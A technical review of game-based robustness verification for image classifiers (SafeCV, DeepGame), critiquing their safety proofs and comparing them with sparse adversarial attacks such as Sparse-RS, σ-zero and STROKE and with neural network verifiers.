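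### Why the 2018 condition fails

The earlier paper by Wicker and colleagues uses a smaller safe region around each grid image. It assumes that the label can't change within an L1 distance of $\tau/2$, and concludes that if no grid image within the search radius is adversarial, no other image within that radius is adversarial either. The proof relies on the claim that these L1 balls cover the whole search region.

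The claim holds for a single pixel, because the grid points are $\tau$ apart on a line and each covers half the gap on either side. With two pixels, an L1 ball is a diamond, so each corner of a square cell covers a triangle with two sides of length $\tau/2$ and an area of $\tau^2/8$. The four triangles cover $\tau^2/2$, which is half the cell. They leave the centre uncovered, since it is at an L1 distance of $\tau$ from every corner.

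The covered share shrinks quickly as pixels are added. In $n$ dimensions, each of the $2^n$ corners covers a volume of $(\tau/2)^n/n!$, so together they cover $1/n!$ of the cell. That share is a sixth for three pixels and less than a millionth for ten.

An adversarial example can therefore lie in the uncovered part. Suppose the original is a two-pixel image (0.4, 0.4), $\tau = 0.2$, and the classifier mislabels only images within an L1 distance of 0.05 from (0.5, 0.5). Every mislabelled image is at least 0.15 from every grid image, so the label is constant within $\tau/2 = 0.1$ of each grid image. No grid image is adversarial, so the classifier would be safe according to the theorem. But (0.5, 0.5) is an adversarial example at an L1 distance of 0.2 from the original.

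Wicker and colleagues allow other distances for the safe regions, provided that the regions cover the search area. L∞ balls of radius $\tau/2$ would work, because they are cubes that tile the space. But the Lipschitz constant would then have to be for L∞ distance, and it can be up to $n$ times as large as the L1 constant.

Their rule for choosing $\tau$ also fails for any continuous classifier that outputs at least two labels, because no positive $\tau$ satisfies it. The rule requires $\tau \le 2\ell/K$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant and $\ell$ is the smallest change in confidence that accompanies a change of label. Two almost identical images can lie on either side of a class boundary. In a two-class problem, the first class might have a probability of 0.501 for one image and 0.499 for the other, so the label changes while the confidence changes by only 0.002. Closer pairs make this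 change as small as desired, so $\ell$ is zero.

Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating $\ell$ from the training and test images. The estimate would usually be positive, but only because few of those images lie right beside a boundary. The guarantee also has to cover the images that lie between the training and test images.

### What the later paper corrects

Wu and colleagues fix the covering by using half the cell's diagonal as the radius, which makes the radius 784 times as large for MNIST under L1. They also replace the single gap $\ell$ with the margin at each grid image, and they account for both the possible fall in the predicted class's probability and the possible rise in a rival's.

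A small error remains at the edge of the search radius $d$. The paper states that grid images inside the radius cover every image inside it, but the nearest grid image may lie outside. For example, with a two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5) and $\tau = d = 0.1$ under L2, the image (0.57, 0.57) is inside the radius, at 0.099 from the original. Its nearest grid image, (0.6, 0.6), is outside, at 0.141 from the original. The nearest grid images inside the radius are 0.076 away from (0.57, 0.57), which is more than half the diagonal of a grid cell (0.071).

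The error bound still holds because it already subtracts half a diagonal. If a search finds no adversarial example within $d$, safety should therefore be claimed only up to $d - \frac{1}{2}d(k,\tau)$. On MNIST, with $d = 1$ and $\tau = 0.0064$, this distance is 0.91 under L2.

### A class boundary breaks the later condition

The corrected condition has to hold at every grid image within the search radius, including those near a class boundary. Let $b$ be an image on a boundary, far enough inside the radius to avoid the edge problem. The top two classes are tied at $b$, so the margin there is zero.

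Some grid image $x'$ lies within $\frac{1}{2}d(k,\tau)$ of $b$. Write $K$ for the largest sum of Lipschitz constants at $x'$. The margin can grow by at most $K$ per unit of distance between $b$ and $x'$, so

$$m(x')\ \le\ K\,\|x'-b\|\ \le\ K \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(k,\tau)$$

But the condition requires $m(x') \ge K \cdot \frac{1}{2}d(k,\tau)$. Both can be true only if all these quantities are equal.

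A finer grid doesn't help. With $K = 10$ and $\tau = 0.0064$, every grid image on MNIST must have a margin of at least 0.896, and the grid image nearest to $b$ can have a margin of at most 0.896. Reducing $\tau$ to 0.001 lowers both numbers to 0.14.

Equality is very unlikely. Under L1 and L2, $b$ would have to be at the exact centre of a cell. A boundary that separates two classes in two or more dimensions is a continuous curve or surface, so it can't consist only of isolated cell centres. Under L∞, a flat boundary exactly halfway between grid images could satisfy the condition, but only if the margin also rose at the maximum rate on both sides.

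The search can use the theorem to certify that a region contains no class boundary, but hardly ever to locate the nearest adversarial example in a region. If the search finds an adversarial example at distance 2, the theorem's condition has almost certainly failed somewhere, so the theorem doesn't show that the nearest one is within $14\tau$ of that distance. Wu and colleagues say their method can reach the exact maximum safe radius, but this theorem doesn't support that claim when the region contains an adversarial example.

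The search can rule out adversarial examples within a distance $r$ if every grid image out to $r + \frac{1}{2}d(k,\tau)$ has the correct label and a large enough margin. The distance $r$ is then a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. A finer grid can bring this bound as close to the maximum safe radius as desired, but nobody knows in advance how fine the grid has to be.

Checking enough grid images is infeasible for an ordinary image. With a margin of 0.9 and a Lipschitz sum of 10, checking the original image alone, without a grid, rules out adversarial examples closer than 0.09. Extending this guarantee to a distance of 0.1 with $\tau = 0.0064$ requires checking grid images up to about 0.19 away. These include every image made by changing any subset of the 784 pixels by one grid step, so there are at least $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, images to check.

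The Lipschitz constant isn't necessary for ordinary image files, because they store each value as one of 256 levels. A grid with $\tau = 1/255$ therefore contains every possible image of a given size. A complete search of the grid would be exact but would take far too long.

### How far the bounds converged

Wu and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search for upper bounds alongside A* or alpha-beta pruning for lower bounds. They plot the results for a few images and give numbers for some of them. Two have both an upper and a lower bound, in L2 distance:

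| Image | Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit 4 | Maximum safe radius | 0.012 | 2.84 |
| CIFAR-10 ship | Feature robustness | 0.42 to 0.56 | 1.75 |

For the digit, the true radius could be anywhere between the lower bound of 0.012 and the upper bound of 2.84, which is about 237 times as large. In L2 distance, the lower bound is a change of about three grey levels out of 255 in one pixel, and the upper bound is roughly the same as turning eight pixels from black to white.

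Even the lower bound of 0.012 is uncertain. A* computes it from the depth of the search tree, although images at the same depth can lie at different L2 distances. The bound also applies only to grid images. Extending it to all images requires subtracting $14\tau$, and the result is positive only if $\tau$ is below about 0.00086. On such a fine grid, changing any 190 pixels by one step each produces an image within 0.012 of the original, so the search couldn't have checked all the possibilities. Wu and colleagues don't report the step size or Lipschitz constants for these runs, so readers can't tell whether the bound holds for another reason.

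They also tested how the gap between the bounds depends on the number of pixels the players may change. They divided the same digit into ten features and allowed changes in two of them, then in more, up to all ten. Each run had 10 iterations of Monte Carlo tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap widened as they added features. Since the true radius lies between the two bounds, a wider gap means that the same number of iterations locates the radius less precisely.

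The bounds for the ship image are closer together. Feature robustness is the largest of the distances for the individual features, so a lower bound for any one feature is also a lower bound for feature robustness, and each search covers only part of the image's 3,072 values. An upper bound requires an attack on every feature. After the first iteration, the most robust feature had an attack at distance 2.38. Shorter attacks then reduced the maximum to 1.94 and, after the third iteration, to 1.75, with a different feature becoming the most robust each time.

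The paper gives the ship's lower bound as 0.48 after three iterations in one sentence, but in another it reports a rise from 0.42 to 0.56 over three iterations. The upper bound is between 3.1 and 4.2 times the lower bound, depending on which figure is right.

Monte Carlo tree search samples at random and can miss an adversarial example, so failing to find one doesn't prove that a feature is robust. Only a complete search or a valid lower bound could prove it. For a speed limit sign, Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that at least one feature is robust, and that the feature player wins, because the search found no adversarial example in that feature.

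The runs were also slow. An A* iteration took minutes at first and could take hours once the tree had grown. In the competitive game, iterations took seconds to minutes for small features and up to hours for large ones. With a small search radius, the computation always finished within minutes, but the guarantee covers only a small region.

Wu and Kwiatkowska later adapted the grid and the cooperative game to video, where the first player chooses among optical flows, which describe movement between frames. Wicker and Kwiatkowska studied the robustness of 3D point cloud classifiers by removing points from the input.

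### How current verifiers compare

Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove properties of a trained network, such as that it has no adversarial examples within a given budget. Most of them calculate what the network could output for a whole region of images at once, so they don't need the grid.

A common method is bound propagation. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. If the input $z$ to a ReLU is between −1 and 2, the output lies between the lines $0$ and $\frac{2}{3}(z+1)$. The verifier encloses every ReLU between two such lines and combines them into limits on the final outputs. If the correct class scores highest even in the worst case these limits allow, no image in the region is adversarial.

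If the limits are too loose, the verifier can split the problem in two, with $z$ negative in one part and positive in the other. The ReLU is exactly a straight line in each part, so the limits get tighter. This procedure, called branch and bound, repeats until it proves the property, finds an adversarial example or runs out of time.

Wu and colleagues argued that their game had an advantage over the bound-propagation tools of the time because it kept improving its bounds as it ran, while those tools produced one bound and stopped. Bound-propagation tools can now also keep improving their bounds by using branch and bound, so the game no longer has this advantage.

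The leading verifiers compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a contest with eight teams and 25 sets of test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), ranks 13 tools on 30 sets. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with an improved version of CROWN, the method Wu and colleagues suggested for estimating Lipschitz constants.

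A typical problem consists of a network, an image, a budget and a time limit. The tool has to either find an adversarial example within the budget or prove that none exists. This is a yes-or-no question, but repeating it with different budgets gives upper and lower bounds on the maximum safe radius.

The competition's problems are much larger than those in the convergence runs. Its networks for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and tools get 100 seconds per image. The largest image classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and its 18 problems range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. A network can be in the competition even if no tool can handle it. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters because their proposers cut them down to make verification feasible.

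The designers of one set of problems ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with an L∞ budget of 2/255 and up to 1,000 seconds per image. The network labelled 83.54% of the unaltered images correctly. The verifier proved that no change within the budget could alter the correct label for 66.04% of all the images, and it ran out of time on 658 images.

These figures can't be compared directly with the MNIST bounds because the distances differ, the hardware is newer, and the network had gone through certified training, which makes proofs easier. Still, α,β-CROWN gave a definite answer for more than 9,000 images, while the game's bounds didn't meet for either of the two images with published numbers.

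Verifiers can also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems designed to catch tools that wrongly declare a network safe. The problems contain hidden adversarial examples that ordinary gradient attacks have trouble finding. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one. Rounding is another difficulty, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers run networks with limited precision. An image very close to a class boundary can therefore get different labels from different software.

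Verifiers need more access to the network than the game does. Every tool in the competition receives the complete network file, and bound propagation uses all the parameters. ACT, which came tenth, draws on earlier work with Monte Carlo tree search, but it also analyses the network's internal structure.

SobolBox, which came twelfth, is the entrant closest to a black-box attack. It treats the network as a function that it can only query. It samples images spread evenly through the region, then searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones. Anyone can check an adversarial example that it finds. If it finds none, it may report that the network is safe, but its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", because the true outputs may go beyond the range that the search found.

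## Measured comparison with gradient-based and other attacks

The safety guarantees rarely hold for ordinary images, so a game-based attack is worth using only if it finds adversarial examples closer to the original image than other attacks do, or finds them faster. Nearly all the evidence comes from two programs. Wicker and colleagues released SafeCV, which uses SIFT features and Monte Carlo tree search, in 2018, and Wu and colleagues followed it with DeepGame. Both teams compared attacks by L0 distance.

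### The 2018 comparison

Wicker and colleagues gave SafeCV up to a minute for each of 1,000 random images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. Any wrong label counted as a success. The table gives the average L0 distance.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| SafeCV | 14.1 | 9 |
| Jacobian saliency map, using probabilities | 17 | 25 |
| Jacobian saliency map, using logits | 20 | 20 |

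On these figures, the game does better than the Jacobian attack and worse than Carlini-Wagner. But Wicker and colleagues measured only SafeCV's row. They copied the other rows from the paper that introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, and that paper used different networks. On MNIST, SafeCV attacked a network with two convolutional layers, while the copied figures come from a network with four. However, the copied figures are for the easiest wrong label to reach, so they suit a comparison with an untargeted attack.

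The CIFAR-10 figures also use different units. Wicker and colleagues note in a footnote that the Carlini-Wagner figure is in changed pixels and the others are in changed colour values, so 5.8 pixels could be from 5.8 to 17.4 values. SafeCV changes whole pixels, so its 9 changed values could be as few as 3 pixels. The CIFAR-10 column therefore can't show which of the two attacks is better. On MNIST, Carlini-Wagner is clearly better, since the images are grey and each pixel has only one value.

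### Six tools under one protocol

Wu and colleagues later ran six tools on the same networks and computer. They used the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, left out those the network already mislabelled, and allowed ten minutes per image. Each distance is the number of pixels changed. L0-TRE is the attack from the sensitivity-measuring tool by Ruan, Wu and colleagues, and DLV is an earlier verification tool that searches a network layer by layer.

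| Tool | MNIST distance | MNIST seconds | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| Jacobian saliency map | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

On MNIST, DeepGame finds the adversarial examples closest to the original images. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE finds slightly closer ones and is about 20 times faster. L0-TRE also measures the sensitivity of individual pixels but does not use a game, so ranking pixels by sensitivity may account for much of DeepGame's success.

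DeepGame's scores come from grey-box features and inadmissible A*, the fast version of the search that gives no lower bound, so they don't measure how DeepGame would do with SIFT features or tree search. The step size was 1, so every move set a colour value to 0 or 1.

The settings may also have weakened some of the competing attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for 100 iterations, compared with 10,000 in its original trials. It still found closer examples than the 2018 figures would suggest, but more iterations might have shortened the distances further. The Jacobian attack needs a target label, so Wu and colleagues ran it towards every wrong label. They don't explain whether the reported figure is the average of all nine attacks or the best one. In the original trials on MNIST, the easiest label needed 17 to 20 changes and the average label 45 to 56, so this choice could affect the result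 a great deal.

The table also has no success rates. When an attack fails on a hard image, that image is left out of the attack's average distance, which makes the attack look better. DeepGame searched only up to 30 changed pixels, while L0-TRE could go up to 100. DeepGame's lower limit probably didn't matter much on MNIST, where its distances average 6.11 with a standard deviation of only 2.48. But a small group of very resistant images could have been left out without affecting those figures.

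### Why SafeCV's MNIST distance doubled

SafeCV's average on MNIST was 14.1 in the 2018 paper and 27.96 in the later one. The difference can't be due to units, because the images are greyscale. It can't be due to chance either, because the later average has a standard error of about 0.6, given a standard deviation of 17.77 and nearly 1,000 images.

SafeCV's search may have stopped too early in the later test. It used an average of 12 seconds per image, although its limit was ten minutes. In 2018 its limit was one minute. DLV's result supports this explanation. Wu and colleagues ran DLV in a mode named "sift_twoPlayer", which suggests that it played much the same game with SIFT features. DLV took 181 seconds per image and reached an average distance of 13.02, close to SafeCV's original figure.

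Other causes could have contributed. The later MNIST network has four convolutional layers and may be harder to fool. The test images also differed, and the later settings let a random playout change up to 75 pixels on MNIST. Nobody seems to have run SafeCV on the later network with the original settings, which would be the easiest way to find out.

The two CIFAR-10 figures, 9 and 9.19, are nearly equal, but the first supposedly counts colour values and the second counts pixels. If SafeCV changed all three colour values of each pixel in 2018, it changed about 3 pixels on average, and the later result is three times worse. The 2018 figure may instead have counted pixels, in which case the results agree.

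If 14.1 is a fairer figure for SafeCV on MNIST, DeepGame's average is 2.3 times shorter, not 4.6 times. That is still a large improvement, but it came from changing both the features and the search algorithm.

### Traffic lights

Wicker and colleagues used SafeCV to attack the network that won a traffic-light recognition contest run by Nexar, a dashboard-camera company. The network labels a photograph as showing a red light, a green light or no light. On 1,000 photographs, SafeCV needed to change an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 colour values and took 0.303 seconds per image.

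In the second test, SafeCV altered 500 photographs that the network had labelled red or no light, and got the network to label all of them green. On average, it changed 3.23 values and took 0.21 seconds per image. If each move changes all three values of a pixel, the average change was about 1.6 pixels in the first test and 1.1 in the second.

Reaching a specific wrong label took fewer changes than reaching any wrong label, which is odd. The tests covered different sets of images, so photographs labelled green may be harder to change. They would need an average of about 6.5 changed values to bring the overall figure up to 4.85. Another possible explanation is that the untargeted search missed some closer examples. Some of the 500 images may also have been green lights that the network had misread, in which case changing the network's label to green would correct a mistake.

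The test shows that this network was very fragile. It gives little reason to credit the game for SafeCV's success, because it included no other attack on the same photographs. SafeCV often needed no more than eight simulations to find a single pixel that changed the label, which suggests that such pixels were common. If 2% of the pixels change the label when turned white, a random search needs only about 50 tries on average.

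Wu and colleagues repeat the distances from this test in their paper. The figures presumably come from the same runs, so they don't count as a replication.

### Large photographs and printed images

Wicker and colleagues also show four attacks on VGG16, a large ImageNet network:

| Original label | New label | Manipulations |
|---|---|---|
| Great white shark | Tiger shark | 113 |
| Crutch | Bakery | 143 |
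| Ice lolly | Nipple | 241 |
| Pinwheel | Radio telescope | 287 |

If each manipulation changes a different pixel, the attacks altered between 0.2% and 0.6% of the pixels. The search can therefore work on large photographs, but four selected examples aren't enough to show how often it works or how far its results are from the best possible ones.

In the printed traffic-light test, the object detector YOLO mislabelled an altered photograph from several viewpoints. As a control, Wicker and colleagues also photographed the unaltered picture, and YOLO recognised its traffic lights correctly, so printing alone did not cause the mistakes.

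Wicker and colleagues printed one altered picture and reported no success rate across angles or distances, so their test can't show how often a printed attack works. They also altered the picture digitally before printing it, which is much easier than changing selected pixels on a real traffic light.

### Sparse attacks since the game papers

Attacks that change only a few pixels, known as sparse attacks, have improved a lot since these comparisons. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a very simple black-box method and one of the most useful. It starts by giving $k$ random pixels random extreme colours, with each colour value set to 0 or 1. At each step, it swaps some of these pixels for others and keeps the swap if the correct class's lead over the others falls. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

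Croce and colleagues tested the attack on 500 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the robust error, the percentage of images the network mislabels under attack, including those it mislabels without an attack. The attacks could change 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image.

| Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | Output scores | 98.2 | 95.8 |
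| Projected gradient descent, L0 version | Whole model | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| CornerSearch | Output scores | 82.0 | 72.0 |
| Jacobian saliency map, simplified | Whole model | 42.6 | 39.6 |

CornerSearch had 600,000 queries per image and ran on only 100 images. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16 on every image the network had labelled correctly, using a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. Each of SafeCV's four published attacks on VGG16 used more than 100 manipulations. The images and exact networks differ, but Sparse-RS almost never failed even at 50 pixels.

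Surprisingly, random search beats attacks with access to the gradient. Croce and colleagues argue that choosing a set of pixels is a discrete problem, and that methods designed for smooth problems get stuck on poor sets. A random swap avoids this because it always produces a valid set of pixels.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, found a better way to use the gradient. They replace the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

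$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With the paper's setting of $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack can follow the gradient of the sum of these values, which it can't do with an ordinary count of changes. The approximation alone tends to leave many tiny changes, so after each step the attack resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the network and lowers it otherwise.

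The next table gives success rates, in per cent, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs when each attack could change 100 colour values. Sparse-PGD is another recent gradient attack, and its figures are for the better of its two versions. The robust networks have defences against L∞ attacks.

| Network | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 89.3 | 95.4 | 99.7 |
| Robust network by Engstrom and colleagues | 81.1 | 85.6 | 94.7 |
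| Robust network by Hendrycks and colleagues | 69.1 | 85.4 | 97.7 |
| Robust network by Debenedetti and colleagues | 45.9 | 66.3 | 78.8 |

σ-zero used an average of 150 to 490 queries at this budget, and Sparse-RS used 390 to 1,170. The two counts mean different things. Cinà and colleagues count each forward and each backward pass through the network as a query, and a backward pass gives the gradient for every colour value at once. They acknowledge that Sparse-RS is not a direct competitor, since it sees only the outputs.

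Sparse-RS also had a limit of 2,000 queries in this comparison, a fifth of its original limit. The lower limit matters on CIFAR-10. Against a network trained to resist L1 attacks, Sparse-RS reached 30.9% with 24 changed values and 2,000 queries. On what appears to be the same network, Croce and colleagues report 38.3% with 10,000 queries, almost equal to σ-zero's 38.7%. In this case, using the gradient seems to reduce the number of queries needed more than it improves the final result.

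Without a fixed budget, σ-zero found adversarial examples with a median of 5 changed values on the undefended ResNet-18, and 3, 13 and 23 on the robust networks. Cinà and colleagues appear to include images that a network already mislabels, which need no change. A defended network that makes more mistakes on unaltered images can therefore have a lower median, so the median of 3 doesn't show that the defence made the network weaker.

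Whether the attack limit counts pixels or colour values has a large effect on the error of robust networks too. Sparse-RS raised the error of the L1-trained CIFAR-10 network to 81.0% when it could change 24 pixels, compared with 38.3% when it could change 24 colour values. For a network trained against L2 attacks, the figures were 85.7% and 63.4%.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Some newer attacks add small shapes to an image instead of changing individual pixels. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of an image with thin rectangles that look like scratches. The attack tries 25 random strokes at a time and adds the most damaging one. Once it has covered enough of the image, it removes one stroke at a time and looks for a better replacement.

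The table gives success rates (%) on ImageNet with a limit of 10,000 queries and about 1% of the image covered. Patch-RS is the version of Sparse-RS that changes one solid patch, and IMPACT evolves several irregular patches.

| Network | Patch-RS | IMPACT | STROKE | Average queries, STROKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.2 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 1,469 |
| VGG-16 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 100 | 231 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 95.8 | 1,106 |

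STROKE took 0.22 seconds per image on ResNet-50 at 2% coverage, compared with 22.53 for IMPACT and 0.77 for Patch-RS. But IMPACT was more successful when the attacker had to reach a random target label on ResNet-50 at 1% coverage, succeeding 38.4% of the time compared with 31.8% for STROKE.

One per cent of a 224-by-224 photograph is about 500 pixels, ten times the smaller budget used for Sparse-RS. STROKE stops adding strokes when the average coverage of a batch reaches the 1% target, so some images may exceed it.

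Other recent attacks also choose where to change the image before choosing how, but without a second player. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) use a stand-in model to rank the pixels, then query the target to choose the change to each one. They guarantee that the loss improves steadily until no single-pixel change can improve it further. This is weaker than finding the nearest adversarial example, because changing two pixels together could still produce a better attack. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a smoothed L0 count to limit how many groups of pixels are changed. These groups are much like the features in the game.

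An attack with a low L0 distance can still be easy to detect. The detector in *USAD* (2026) had a detection power of 1.000 in nearly all its tests on sparse attacks, which included Sparse-PGD with 10 to 100 changed pixels. The changed pixels often stand out sharply from their neighbours because sparse attacks don't limit the size of each change.

None of the rival attacks in the main comparisons by Croce and colleagues, Cinà and colleagues or Gupta and colleagues is game-based. SafeCV and DeepGame therefore have no scores on these newer tests, and their old scores can't be used instead. For instance, DeepGame's average of 6.11 pixels on an undefended MNIST network and σ-zero's median of 16 on a robust one don't show which attack is better.

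A rough query count suggests that DeepGame would scale poorly to ImageNet. As published, its A* search scores every possible change to a single value before choosing the next image to expand. An MNIST digit has 784 values that can each go up or down, so each expansion takes 1,568 queries. An attack on six pixels needs at least six expansions, or more than 9,000 queries. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, the first expansion alone would take about 300,000 queries, 30 times the limit in the Sparse-RS tests. Sampling the changes would reduce the number of queries, but it would also change the search algorithm.

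### The families side by side

The times in this table come from different computers and image sizes, so only large differences are meaningful. "Small images" means MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Family | Access | Distance | Queries per image | Time per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game with SIFT and tree search (SafeCV) | Labels are enough | L0 in tests, others possible | Not reported | 12–26 s, small images | Nearest example on the grid, but only after a full search |
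| Game with ranked pixels and fast A* (DeepGame) | Output scores | L0 in tests, others possible | Roughly 10,000 on MNIST (estimate) | 4–5 s, small images | None |
| Sensitivity ranking (L0-TRE) | Output scores | L0 | Not reported | 0.2–0.3 s, small images | None from the attack alone |
| Fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent | Whole model | Usually L∞ or L2 | One gradient per step | Not reported | None for deep networks |
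| Carlini-Wagner | Whole model | L0, L2 or L∞ | Up to thousands of gradients | 16–17 s, small images | None |
| Jacobian saliency map | Whole model | L0 | Gradients of every class at each step | 1–3 s, small images | None |
| Smoothed L0 gradient (σ-zero) | Whole model | L0 | Up to 2,000 passes | 1–6 s, ImageNet | None |
| Random search (Sparse-RS) | Output scores | L0 or patch size | 171 on average for VGG-16 with 150 pixels | 0.3–1.1 s, ImageNet | None |
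| Random strokes (STROKE) | Output scores | Covered area | 176–1,469 on average, untargeted | 0.2 s, ImageNet | None |
| Reinforcement learning (RIBA) | Output scores | L∞ | 107–311 on average | Not reported | None |
| Trained generator | Stand-in model | L∞ | None before the attack | One pass, after long training | Lower bound on the loss, only for convex classes |
| Bound-propagation verifier | Whole model | Often L∞ | Does not rely on queries | Up to 1,000 s, CIFAR-10 | Proof of safety within a budget, if it finishes |

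Unlike other attacks, the game was meant to give a lower bound on the maximum safe radius, but its published upper and lower bounds remained far apart even on an MNIST digit. Random search is now a much better-tested choice for an attacker who sees only output scores, and an attacker with access to the whole model can use σ-zero.

SafeCV's playouts can work with only the classifier's labels, which is an advantage over Sparse-RS, STROKE and RIBA, which need scores. A fair test of that advantage would compare SafeCV with other label-only attacks, but neither game paper includes this comparison.

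### An experiment to isolate the game

Cooperating players can't reach a closer adversarial example than a single searcher could. An experiment should therefore test whether choosing a feature before a pixel helps the search find a close example sooner. It would need to vary three parts of the attack separately.

| Part | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Features | SIFT keypoints, keypoints at random positions, pixels ranked by sensitivity, random groups of pixels |
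| Search | Tree search, A*, greedy search, random swaps as in Sparse-RS |
| Order of choice | Feature first and then pixel, or pixel directly |

The third row tests the effect of the game. For a fair comparison, the direct version should give each pixel the same initial chance of selection as the two-player version. For example, if the feature player picks a feature with probability 0.3 and the pixel player then picks one of its ten pixels with equal probability, the direct version should pick each of those pixels with probability 0.03.

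These two versions would behave identically in a purely random search. They can differ only if the search tracks how well each feature has done. In tree search, one successful pixel raises the whole feature's score, so the search tries other pixels from that feature more often. If two-stage choice helped with ranked pixels but not with random groups, the benefit would come from the grouping rather than from having a second player.

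All versions should attack the same images and networks, set pixels only to 0 or 1, and measure distance by the number of pixels changed. They should have the same query limit, including any queries used for ranking. The results should give the share of images fooled at each distance, so that failures remain visible.

A thousand images would probably be enough. If the difference between two versions typically varies by 5 pixels from one image to the next, that sample would give the average difference to within about 0.3 pixels. Repeating each search with several random seeds would show how much of the variation comes from randomness in the search. Running Sparse-RS and σ-zero on the same undefended and robust networks would show whether the best version of the game is competitive with them.

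The competitive game needs a different baseline. When the pixel player can change a whole feature in one turn, an ordinary sparse attack restricted to one feature at a time could also estimate feature robustness. The experiment could then compare how quickly each method lowers its upper bound on that robustness.
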